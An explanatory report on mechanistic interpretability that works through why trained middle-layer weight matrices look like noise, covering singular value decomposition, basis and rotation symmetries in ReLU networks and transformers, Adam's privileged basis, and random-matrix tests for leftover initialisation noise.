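# Why trained weight matrices can look random in the middle layers while the network computes a clean algorithm

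## What does it mean for a weight matrix to look random?

A neural network stores what it learns during training in tables of numbers called weight matrices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's procedure from these numbers, much as an engineer might recover a program's logic from its compiled code. They often have difficulty because the matrices in the middle layers look like random noise, even in a small network that answers every question in its task correctly by a procedure that fits in a few lines of mathematics. Whether these matrices are actually random depends on what "random" means, and people use the word in at least three senses here.

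### Layers, hidden units and the end-to-end map

A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry of the result and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. In symbols, layer i turns the previous list aᵢ₋₁ into

aᵢ = f(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the weight matrix, bᵢ holds the constants and f is the nonlinearity. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, two successive matrices would do nothing that their product could not do alone.

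Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, study a network of this kind that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It takes in a photograph as 3,072 numbers, passes it through three middle layers of 512 hidden units each, and outputs ten scores. Neither the photographs nor the class labels determine what a hidden unit should stand for. The first weight matrix has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, the next two are 512 by 512, with 262,144 entries each, and the last has 10 rows and 512 columns. The entry in row j and column k sets how strongly unit k in one layer affects unit j in the next.

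The end-to-end map is the function from the network's input (here, pixels) to its output (scores). The training examples constrain each matrix only through its effect on this map.

### A matrix as directions and gains

The entries of a matrix are often a poor description of what it does. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives another description. It factors any matrix W as U S V^T, where the columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. The diagonal entries of S, called the singular values, are the gains applied along each input direction. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions.

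A small case shows the working. Let W have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). To find the input directions, multiply the transpose of W by W, which gives the matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). This product stretches the direction (1, 1) by 45 and the direction (1, −1) by 5, without turning either of them. The gains of W are the square roots of those numbers, about 6.71 and 2.24. Now feed the two directions, scaled to length one, through W itself:

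- (1, 1)/√2 becomes (3, 9)/√2, which is 6.71 times the unit vector (1, 3)/√10.
- (1, −1)/√2 becomes (3, −1)/√2, which is 2.24 times the unit vector (3, −1)/√10.

So W reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 3) with a large gain, and it reads (1, −1) and writes (3, −1) with a gain a third as large. Each trio of input direction, gain and output direction is a singular component, and the matrix is the sum of its components:

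```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Some researchers use these components to interpret networks. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, use the components with the largest gains as a guide to the features that matter most to an image classifier. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes applying the same decomposition to transformers instead of training a second network to explain the first.

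The rank of a matrix is the number of its gains that are not zero. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (8, 6), an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare linear-algebra lecture summary, has rank one. Its second row is twice its first, so one component with gain √125 accounts for the whole matrix. Trained matrices seldom have gains of exactly zero, so it is more useful to count the components the network needs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports such a count for a network that applies one 256 by 256 matrix to its hidden units at every step. The network needed only 32 of that matrix's components, and 12 from each of its other matrices, for perfect accuracy on an arithmetic task. With only the leftover components, accuracy fell to 0.885%, the rate for guessing among 113 answers. The leftovers in the 256 by 256 matrix still made up about a tenth of the sum of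 its gains, so a noticeable share of a matrix can be irrelevant to the task.

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies Q^T Q = I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). It turns or reflects a list of numbers, viewed as an arrow in space, without changing any length or angle. We call both operations rotations. All the gains of Q equal 1. Multiplying W by a rotation can change every entry of W, but it changes only the directions and leaves the gains alone, since QW = (QU) S V^T.

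### Three senses of "random"

In the weakest sense, a weight matrix looks random if its heat map, a grid with one coloured cell per weight, has no visible stripes, blocks or diagonal lines.

In a second sense, a weight matrix looks random if its entries behave like independent draws from the same bell curve, so their histogram has that shape and no entry helps predict another.

In the third sense it is the singular values and vectors that match what random matrix theory predicts for noise. Thamm and colleagues use three of these predictions:

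- The singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix of size n whose entries have standard deviation σ, they fill the range from 0 to 2σ√n, and their histogram traces a quarter of an ellipse.
- Neighbouring singular values rarely lie very close together. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, a gap of size s has probability density (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4), which drops to zero at s = 0.
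- The entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, the Porter–Thomas distribution.

A matrix can pass the first test and fail the third badly. For example, the identity matrix of size 512 copies every input to the matching output. Multiplying it on the left by one random rotation and on the right by another removes the diagonal line from its heat map and leaves no visible pattern. The result is itself a random rotation. Jiang (2006), in *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated*, proved that as n grows, a corner block of such a matrix (rescaled by √n) becomes statistically indistinguishable from independent normal numbers, provided that both sides of the block grow more slowly than √n. If the sides grow in proportion to √n, a difference remains however large the matrix becomes. For n = 512, √n is about 23, so the theorem suggests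 that the resemblance holds for small blocks but not for the whole matrix.

The rotated identity's structure remains in the relations between whole columns. Any two of its columns are exactly orthogonal, whereas the cosine between two columns of independent noise of this size typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. This difference wouldn't be visible in a heat map, but it is clear from the singular values, because all 512 of the rotated identity's equal 1.

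The table sets this matrix beside three others of the same size and the same total squared weight.

| Matrix (512 by 512) | Heat map | Histogram of entries | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | No pattern | Bell curve | Spread from 0 to 2 |
| Identity between two random rotations | No pattern | Bell curve | All exactly 1 |
| Diagonal of 256 equal gains and 256 zeros, between two random rotations | No pattern | Bell curve | 256 at 1.41, 256 at 0 |
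| Singular values of a noise matrix, placed on a diagonal | One diagonal line | Almost all zeros | Spread from 0 to 2 |

The bottom row is the reverse case: a heat map with an obvious pattern and singular values that no test could tell from noise.

The test on singular vectors needs more care than the test on singular values. If a diagonal matrix whose gains all differ is randomly rotated on both sides, its singular vectors become the columns of the two rotations, whose entries follow a bell curve and look like noise. The entries of a singular vector describe its direction relative to the hidden units. If the choice of hidden coordinates was arbitrary, a direction that the network uses for a specific purpose will look as random as one it doesn't use.

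A matrix that passes every test for randomness may still hold learned information. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network trained to imitate another network of the same design whose weights are random. If it imitates that network perfectly, it has learned everything it could, yet random matrix analysis of its weights would find no sign of learning. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) examined three trained language models (BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B) and found that some types of matrix depart substantially from the Marchenko–Pastur law, while others stay close to their state before training.

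### What counts as a clean algorithm

In this report, a "clean algorithm" is a short description of a network's computation, in known operations, that predicts both the network's outputs and the effects of intervening on its internals.

The shortness requirement rules out a table of answers. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* makes this point with a comparison to software. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, but a programmer can understand a program without checking them all, because the code is a "non-exponential description" of its behaviour. The requirement about interventions rules out a formula that gives the same answers as the network but computes them differently.

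The running example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the task is to return the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and found that it converts each number into angles on a few circles, adds the angles and picks the answer that best fits the results.

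That description meets both parts of the definition reasonably well. A formula built from it accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. It also identifies the few frequencies, or rates of winding round the circle, on which the computation depends. When Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance slightly improved. This agreement holds for networks trained in a particular way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sum.

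### Why the middle is harder than the ends

The first and last matrices of a network are often readable because we know what the first matrix's inputs and the last matrix's outputs represent. In the photograph classifier, each column of the first matrix corresponds to one colour value of one pixel, so we can display a row of 3,072 weights as a picture. Each row of the last matrix corresponds to one of the ten classes. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers commonly publish pictures of first-layer weights in vision models, which connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, but seldom look at the weights of later layers.

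A weight matrix in a middle layer connects hidden units to other hidden units. Its entry in row 214 and column 87 is how strongly one unit affects another, but we don't know what either unit represents. Olah compares this with a line of code such as y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. A weight's meaning likewise depends on the activations (the values that the units take) on either side of it.

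Known labels help only if they are in a useful order. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a small transformer to multiply modulo 113, a task closely related to the running example, and examined its embedding matrix, which has a row of 128 numbers for each integer from 1 to 112. With the rows in counting order, a frequency analysis of the columns was almost flat, and earlier researchers had concluded that networks need all frequencies for multiplication. Nguyen then sorted the rows, without changing the weights, by discrete logarithm, which is the power of 3 that equals a given integer modulo 113. This ordering turns multiplication into addition. Four sharp frequencies appeared, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a flat spectrum and approaches 1 for a concentrated one, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Heat maps of the hidden units' activity, which looked noisy in counting order,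 showed diagonal stripes. The number of hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512.

Nguyen could find that order because the integers have a known arithmetic. Hidden units have no such labels to sort by, and how disordered they can look depends on where the nonlinearity acts. A function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the individual units natural directions for the network to use. Olah notes that learned features often line up with single units, though many units are still hard to interpret this way. Other hidden coordinates have no such function acting on them, including those of the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to. In theory these coordinates are arbitrary, and the disorder may be a rotation that no reordering of rows and columns can undo. Anthropic's *Privileged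 Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice they are not wholly arbitrary. Even when a matrix looks disordered, a change of coordinates can reveal structure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) rewrote the middle matrices of a modular-addition network in directions taken from its input and output matrices, and found a regular pattern like rows of dominoes, with only two significant values for most hidden units.

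## Why does training leave the middle layers in an arbitrary basis?

A network's hidden basis is the set of coordinate directions used to express its middle-layer activations. Many different hidden bases give the same end-to-end map, provided that the matrices on either side of the layer change to match. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures errors in the network's outputs and is therefore the same in all of these bases. Unless something else in the network or the training method favours a readable basis, the random starting weights determine which one the network ends up with.

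### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

Take two successive matrices, W₁ and then W₂, with no nonlinearity between them. Let G be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. Since G^-1 G is the identity,

W₂ W₁ = W₂ (G^-1 G) W₁ = (W₂ G^-1)(G W₁).

A network with the matrices G W₁ and W₂ G^-1 therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activations are G h instead of h. If the layer adds a constant b₁, replacing it with G b₁ keeps the output the same, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey of such changes, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer's basis freedom is the set of all G that can be applied at that layer in this way without changing the network's output.

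G has as many entries as a square middle matrix of the same width. If W₂ is square and invertible, we can choose G = W₂, which turns the second matrix into the identity and multiplies W₂ into the first. In a purely linear network, then, we can learn very little from the entries of a single middle matrix alone.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of optimal weights for two-layer linear networks. One of their tasks was to place items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Requiring the smallest total squared weight removes most of this freedom, but the hidden activations can still be rotated arbitrarily. The activations in these minimal networks looked unstructured, but the inner products between items, which a rotation doesn't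 affect, partly reflected the hierarchy.

### Three matrices with a simple product

A small linear network shows how this produces a messy middle matrix:

```
W₁ = | 1.6  -0.6 |    W₂ = | 1.44  0.08 |    W₃ = |  1.2  1.6 |
     | 1.2   0.8 |         | 0.92  1.44 |         | -0.8  0.6 |
```

The product W₂W₁ has rows (2.4, −0.8) and (3.2, 0.6), and W₃W₂W₁ has rows (8, 0) and (0, 1). The whole network therefore multiplies its first input by 8 and copies its second.

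Each of the three matrices is the same simple matrix, D = diag(2, 1), with rotations attached. Let R₁ be a rotation by about 37 degrees, with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and let R₂ be a rotation by about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then

- W₁ = R₁ D
- W₂ = R₂ D R₁^T
- W₃ = D R₂^T

In the product, R₁^T cancels R₁ and R₂^T cancels R₂, which leaves D three times over: diag(8, 1).

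W₁ has a rotation on its output side only, because the network's inputs have a fixed meaning. Its columns are still perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, so a reader could find the two gains by measuring the columns. The same is true of the rows of W₃. W₂ has a rotation on both sides, and neither its rows nor its columns are perpendicular. Its columns have lengths of about 1.71 and 1.44, which match neither gain, although a singular value decomposition would recover both. *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2019) calls matrices like these "scrambled".

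Any other two angles would give the same product. If both rotations are 45 degrees, W₂ has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which look neat and symmetrical. That pattern comes from the choice of angles, and the network computes the same function as before.

### How much freedom each architecture has

A nonlinearity between two weight matrices removes most of the freedom to change basis. If f is the nonlinearity, a change of basis A before it leaves the network's output the same only if some matrix B satisfies f(Az) = B f(z) for every z. The next weight matrix can then absorb the inverse of B. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices A qualify for several common nonlinearities. For the ReLU, these are the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. For example,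 doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

A rotation fails this condition. For example, the ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). Rotating these inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. B would have to map (1, 0) to both of these points, so no such B exists.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on small image classifiers. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy fell much less after random reorderings and rescalings than after random rotations, as the theory predicts.

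*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that for some networks of every architecture, reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function the network computes, but that a non-negligible share of networks allow other changes. For example, if a unit in the second hidden layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive constant, its total is never negative, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. The ReLU therefore leaves the total unchanged, and two such units can be mixed to some extent as if they were linear.

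Transformers contain several kinds of hidden coordinates. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, computes a query W_Q x from one position and a key W_K y from another. Their inner product, x^T W_Q^T W_K y, sets how strongly the first position attends to the second. Replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M^-1)^T W_K does not change this product for any invertible M. The head also computes a value W_V y and sends it to the output through W_O. Only the product W_O W_V affects the output, so replacing W_V with G W_V and W_O with W_O G^-1 changes nothing for any invertible G. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the products W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V, rather than the four separate matrices, as the proper description of a head.

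Rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding word order, reduces the first of these freedoms. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the position in the text, and a change of basis has to commute with those rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that only separate rotations within each pair do so. For a head with 64 coordinates, that leaves 32 free angles, compared with 2,016 for a general rotation. Scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor still leaves its output unchanged, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), and the position encoding doesn't affect the freedom between value and output. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share one value rotation.

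The residual stream has a single basis for the whole network, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. Without normalisation, any invertible change of basis would leave the network's output the same, provided that every matrix touching the stream changed to match. Most current models normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, one common method, divides the activations by their root mean square, which depends only on the Euclidean length of the activation vector. Rotating the stream preserves that length, so the rotation can be applied before or after RMSNorm with the same result. This is not true of a stretch along some directions. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, derive that the remaining freedom is one rotation, shared by all layers, and one overall scale. The next weight matrix can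 exactly absorb RMSNorm's learned gain for each coordinate, so the gain does not tie the stream to particular axes. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the activations. Li and Shen convert it to RMSNorm by building that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, and the rotations then act on the part of the stream with zero mean.

Anthropic tested the rotation on a trained language model with 200 million parameters, 1,280 residual coordinates and a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain. The researchers applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss rose from about 3.02 by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

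In the table, n is the number of hidden coordinates at the place in question.

| Place | Changes that preserve the output | Continuous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear segment | Any invertible matrix | n² |
| Across a ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | n |
| Across a tanh (an S-shaped function) | Reordering, sign flips | None |
| Query to key in one head | Any invertible matrix | n² |
| Query to key, with rotary embedding | Rotation within each pair, rescaling | n/2 angles, plus scales |
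| Value to output in one head | Any invertible matrix | n² |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | One shared rotation and one scale | n(n − 1)/2 + 1 |

These freedoms appear to account for much of the difference between separately trained models. Li and Shen took pairs of independently trained language models with the same design and blended their weights in varying proportions. For the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia (a family of open language models), the worst blend had a loss 6.28 above the average of the two originals. Searching over output-preserving changes to both models reduced this excess to 0.18, while matching the models by the similarity of their weights, without that search, only reduced it to 6.04. The search minimised the loss of the blends directly, so it shows that the two models blend well in some bases, but it doesn't prove that they differ only in basis. The excess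 also remained much higher for a larger model, OLMo-7B, than for Pythia models of similar size.

### Shuffled matrices and mixed matrices

The freedoms in the table change a matrix's appearance in two ways. Reordering hidden units moves whole rows or columns of a weight matrix without changing any of the numbers. A general rotation or other invertible change mixes directions, so each new entry is a weighted sum of old ones. In the three-matrix example, swapping two hidden units would turn the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) of D into (0, 1) and (2, 0), while the mixed matrix W₂ contains none of D's original entries.

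*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) makes the same distinction for attention. Reordering the heads relabels identical parts, which is a discrete change, while changes inside a head form a continuous family.

Shuffling the rows and columns of an identity matrix scatters the dots in its heat map, but each row still has one dot, and sorting the rows restores the diagonal line. No reordering can restore the line in the randomly rotated matrix described earlier.

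This limits how much basis freedom can explain. Reordering and positive rescaling never turn a zero into another number or change a sign. If a matrix between two ReLU layers, like those in the photograph classifier that Thamm and colleagues studied, is dense and noise-like, every matrix these changes can produce is also dense, so the disorder needs a different cause. The network's features may not line up with single units, or most of the weights may be left over from the random start. Basis freedom is a much better explanation for matrices in linear segments, inside attention heads and along the residual stream.

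### Why the random starting weights choose

Equal loss doesn't by itself rule out a preference, since a training method could still drift towards a particular basis. Plain gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, does not do so for rotations. Suppose one run starts from W₁ and W₂, and a second starts from the rotated versions Q W₁ and W₂ Q^T. The gradient for the first matrix in the second run is Q times the gradient g in the first run. With a step size η, the second run therefore moves to

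Q W₁ − η Q g = Q (W₁ − η g),

which is the first run's new matrix, rotated. The same reasoning applies to W₂ and to every later step. The two runs end with identical end-to-end maps and with hidden bases that differ by exactly Q.

If the starting weights are independent draws from one bell curve, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so W₁ and Q W₁ are equally likely starting points. Every rotation of the final hidden basis is then equally likely too. With hundreds of hidden units, the chance of landing near a tidy basis is negligible.

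In one special case, we can follow the choice of basis through training exactly. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) studied linear networks in which each layer's output directions start out equal to the next layer's input directions. They proved that for certain tasks, including learning a given matrix directly, gradient descent then changes only the gains and never the directions. The three-matrix example meets these conditions if we start with W₁ = 0.1 R₁, W₂ = 0.1 R₂R₁^T and W₃ = 0.1 R₂^T, and train the network with small steps to reproduce diag(8, 1). In each matrix, one gain grows from 0.1 to 2 and the other from 0.1 to 1, while R₁ and R₂ stay fixed. This gives the three matrices above. If both rotations had started as the identity, all three trained matrices would have been diag(2, 1). For most tasks, however, the directions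 do move during training.

Stretches behave differently from rotations. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that multiplying a head's queries by a factor and dividing its keys by the same factor changes the two gradients in opposite proportions, so training from the rescaled start can follow a different path. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer linear network with two hidden units. Its matrix G can vary in four independent ways, three of them stretches and one a rotation. Under gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the three distinct entries of W₂^T W₂ − W₁W₁^T stay constant, so the random start determines their values whatever the training data.

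The argument about rotations also applies to transformers. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that two transformers whose residual streams differ by a rotation give the same outputs at every step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data) if they see the same data in the same order. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the equivalent claim for attention heads on addition modulo 47, a smaller version of the clock task. He trained pairs of two-layer transformers that initially computed the same function, but in one copy the queries and keys of each head had been rotated at random. Under SGD, the two copies differed no more than copies that initially differed only by noise the size of rounding error.

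### What makes some bases special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis "privileged" when something about the network makes the basis directions different from other directions. An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU is the clearest example, and it may encourage features to align with single units.

Godfrey and colleagues found evidence of this in image classifiers. They counted how many hidden directions matched a concept people recognise, first for single units and then for increasingly rotated combinations of units. Rotation reduced the count in a standard network with a ReLU at the layer studied, but not in two networks with no activation function there. This suggests that looking at single units makes sense after a ReLU but has no particular justification elsewhere. Even after a ReLU, single units may not match features, since Elhage and colleagues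 show that features often fail to line up with the axes of a privileged basis.

The training method can also privilege a basis. Most transformers are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), gradient descent moves along (3, 4), but Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along the first axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. So the direction of Adam's step depends on the basis in which the weights are stored.

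In Singh's experiment, the rotated copies diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training, the product of the query and key matrices differed by 56% between them. That product doesn't depend on the basis, so Adam had led the two copies to compute attention differently. But reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, so the order of the coordinates in any basis it favours is still arbitrary.

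Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes appears to affect the residual stream, where the architecture alone gives no reason to expect special axes. In Anthropic's model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. Anthropic measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a typical activation list should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 when the basis was randomly rotated. Replacing LayerNorm with the rotation-invariant RMSNorm didn't remove the effect, and further tests made limited numerical precision an unlikely cause, which left Adam as the most likely one.

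Caples and Neuhaus then tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter language model twice on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum (which adds a running average of past gradients). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. We find this fairly convincing evidence that Adam is the cause, though it comes from one small model, and nobody has yet explained in detail how Adam's rescaling produces the extreme coordinates.

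It is less clear whether a privileged residual basis helps a network learn. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. But Anthropic trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these models performed as well as the original. The two results are compatible because Anthropic rotated the activations passing between layers, while Adam still updated each weight in its usual coordinates.

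Sparsity penalties, which penalise nonzero weights, break the symmetry more directly. A common one is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the three example matrices this sum is 4.2 + 3.88 + 4.2 = 12.28. For three copies of diag(2, 1) it is 9, the smallest total that any choice of rotations can reach. The penalty therefore favours the tidy version, up to the order and signs of the hidden units. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 15 in both cases, so it favours neither.

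## How much of a trained weight matrix really is random?

Basis freedom cannot explain why a matrix between two ReLU layers looks like dense noise, but some of that noise may be left over from the random initial weights. In a wide network, training can change each weight so little that the matrix, measured weight by weight, is still almost entirely random. These small changes can nevertheless affect the layer's output as much as all the random weights together, because their effects add up instead of cancelling.

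### How tiny changes add up

A middle layer might connect 4,096 hidden units to another 4,096. Researchers commonly draw each starting weight from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of input units, which gives 1/64 here. If the incoming activations have a typical size of 1, each unit in the next layer adds up 4,096 products of size about 1/64 with random signs. Most of the sum cancels, and the remainder grows with the square root of the number of terms, so its typical size is 64 × 1/64 = 1.

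Training has to change those totals by a similar amount if the layer is to do something new. For a single training example, gradient descent changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g hᵀ,

where h lists the incoming activations, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's totals and η is the step size. When the network sees the same example again, this change adds −η gⱼ (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) to the total of unit j. The squares are all positive, so nothing cancels. Changes of only 1/4,096 per weight are therefore enough to move the total by 1.

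*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) works out this comparison for matrices of any shape. It distinguishes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, from the spectral norm, the largest gain. The table gives both norms for the example, leaving out constant factors in the learned change.

| Quantity (n = 4,096) | Random start | Learned change of rank one |
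|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4,096 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 64 | 1 |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 |

A typical entry of the change is 1/64 the size of a typical entry of the starting matrix, but the spectral norm of the change is half that of the starting matrix. The cosine between the starting and trained matrices, each flattened into a vector, is 0.9999, and a heat map would show no difference between them. Researchers sometimes say that the weights of very wide networks don't move during training, but Yang and colleagues point out that whether this is true depends on the norm.

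Experiments tested the theory on small ReLU networks trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 photographs, with hidden layers of between 16 and 4,096 units. With starting weights and step sizes scaled according to the theory, the middle matrix's relative change in spectral norm stayed roughly constant as the width grew, while its relative change in Frobenius norm shrank. Under the older neural tangent parametrization, the relative change in spectral norm also shrank, in proportion to 1/√n for width n, and so did the change in the hidden activations. So networks can keep learning new features at any width, but only with suitable step sizes.

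In practice, each step averages the gradients of many examples, so the change no longer has rank one, but it stays close to low rank. In networks with 300 hidden units, a rough count of the directions in an update, its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, stayed below 10 even for large batches.

The argument applies to matrices with many rows and many columns. For a readout with a single row of n weights, the scaling that Yang and colleagues recommend makes the starting weights about 1/n in size, the same as the changes made by training. Leftover noise from the starting weights is therefore mainly a problem in the middle layers.

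### When less of the start survives

The factor of 64 describes scaling with width and leaves out constants that can be large. In a long training run, changes accumulate and spread over more directions. Suppose training eventually builds 100 components with a gain of 5 each. Their squared weights sum to 2,500, compared with 4,096 for the noise, so the learned components make up about 38% of the matrix's total squared weight.

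The size of the starting weights also matters. If we make them a hundred times smaller, the largest random gain falls from 2 to 0.02, and one learned component with a gain of 1 outweighs the noise even in individual entries.

Weight decay can erase the random initial weights. The AdamW optimiser applies it by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which are usual values in research on small arithmetic networks, 40,000 steps shrink the initial values by a factor of about 10¹⁷. If the middle layers of such a network still look random, leftover initialisation isn't the reason. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which are closer to the settings for language models, 100,000 steps would shrink the initial values to about 5% of their original size.

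Weight decay alone leaves noise looking random, since it shrinks every entry by the same factor. For example, *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the attention-output matrix (W_O) in one layer of Pythia stayed close to the random prediction during training, and that regularisation was the main influence on its singular values. Because decay reduces the variance, a comparison with random matrices should use the variance of the trained matrix rather than that of its starting distribution.

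### Testing image classifiers for leftover noise

Researchers often don't have a published model's starting weights, so they need a way to detect leftover noise using only the trained matrix. One way is to compare the matrix with the predictions of random matrix theory.

The Marchenko–Pastur range given earlier was for square matrices. For a noise matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is at most n, the range runs from σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) to σ√n (1 + √(m/n)). A matrix with four times as many rows as columns has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n, so a gain below or above that range is suspicious.

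Even so, a learned component may not show up in the spectrum. By a standard result of random matrix theory, if a square noise matrix has singular values from 0 to 2, adding one component produces a singular value outside that range only if the component's gain θ is above 1. The new value then appears near θ + 1/θ. A component with a gain of 3 would produce a singular value near 3.33. The rank-one change in the table above has a gain of 1, so it would not be visible in the spectrum.

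Thamm and colleagues also compare the entries of each singular vector with the Porter–Thomas bell curve. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates the probability (the p-value) of a gap at least that large arising by chance. For noise, the p-values average about 0.5. A run of values near zero suggests that training has shaped those vectors.

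Thamm and colleagues applied these tests in 2022 to their ten-class photograph classifier. In the second weight matrix, most singular values still followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko–Pastur curve, with parameters close to those before training. A few were larger than any in the initial random matrix. The entries of the singular vectors for these large values departed from the bell curve, but those of most other vectors still followed it.

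The gaps between neighbouring singular values also fitted the random prediction, with a p-value of 0.40. So did the gaps in the fully connected layers of three larger image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.92. Thamm and colleagues conclude that these matrices consist of a random bulk from initialisation plus a low-rank part that holds what the network learned.

The gap test is weak evidence for this, and less informative than the singular vectors, because a very broad family of random matrices passes it. Thamm and colleagues found good agreement with the random-matrix prediction even after making a network's weights move a long way.

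Their comparison of training regimes shows how much these tests can miss. They multiplied the network's output scores by a number α and divided the loss by α². A large α lets tiny weight changes have a large effect on the output (lazy learning), while a small α forces the weights to change more (rich learning).

| Regime | α | Test accuracy | Singular values, second matrix | Singular vectors, second matrix |
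|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | Many large outliers | Depart from noise at both ends |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | Some large outliers | Depart from noise at the largest gains |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | Almost as before training | Look like noise throughout |

The lazy network classified half of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes, yet the tests found no sign of learning in its second matrix. To check whether all the learning had happened in the other layers, Thamm and colleagues reset the second matrix to its starting weights. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%, so training had changed the matrix in a way that the tests missed but that added about eight percentage points of accuracy.

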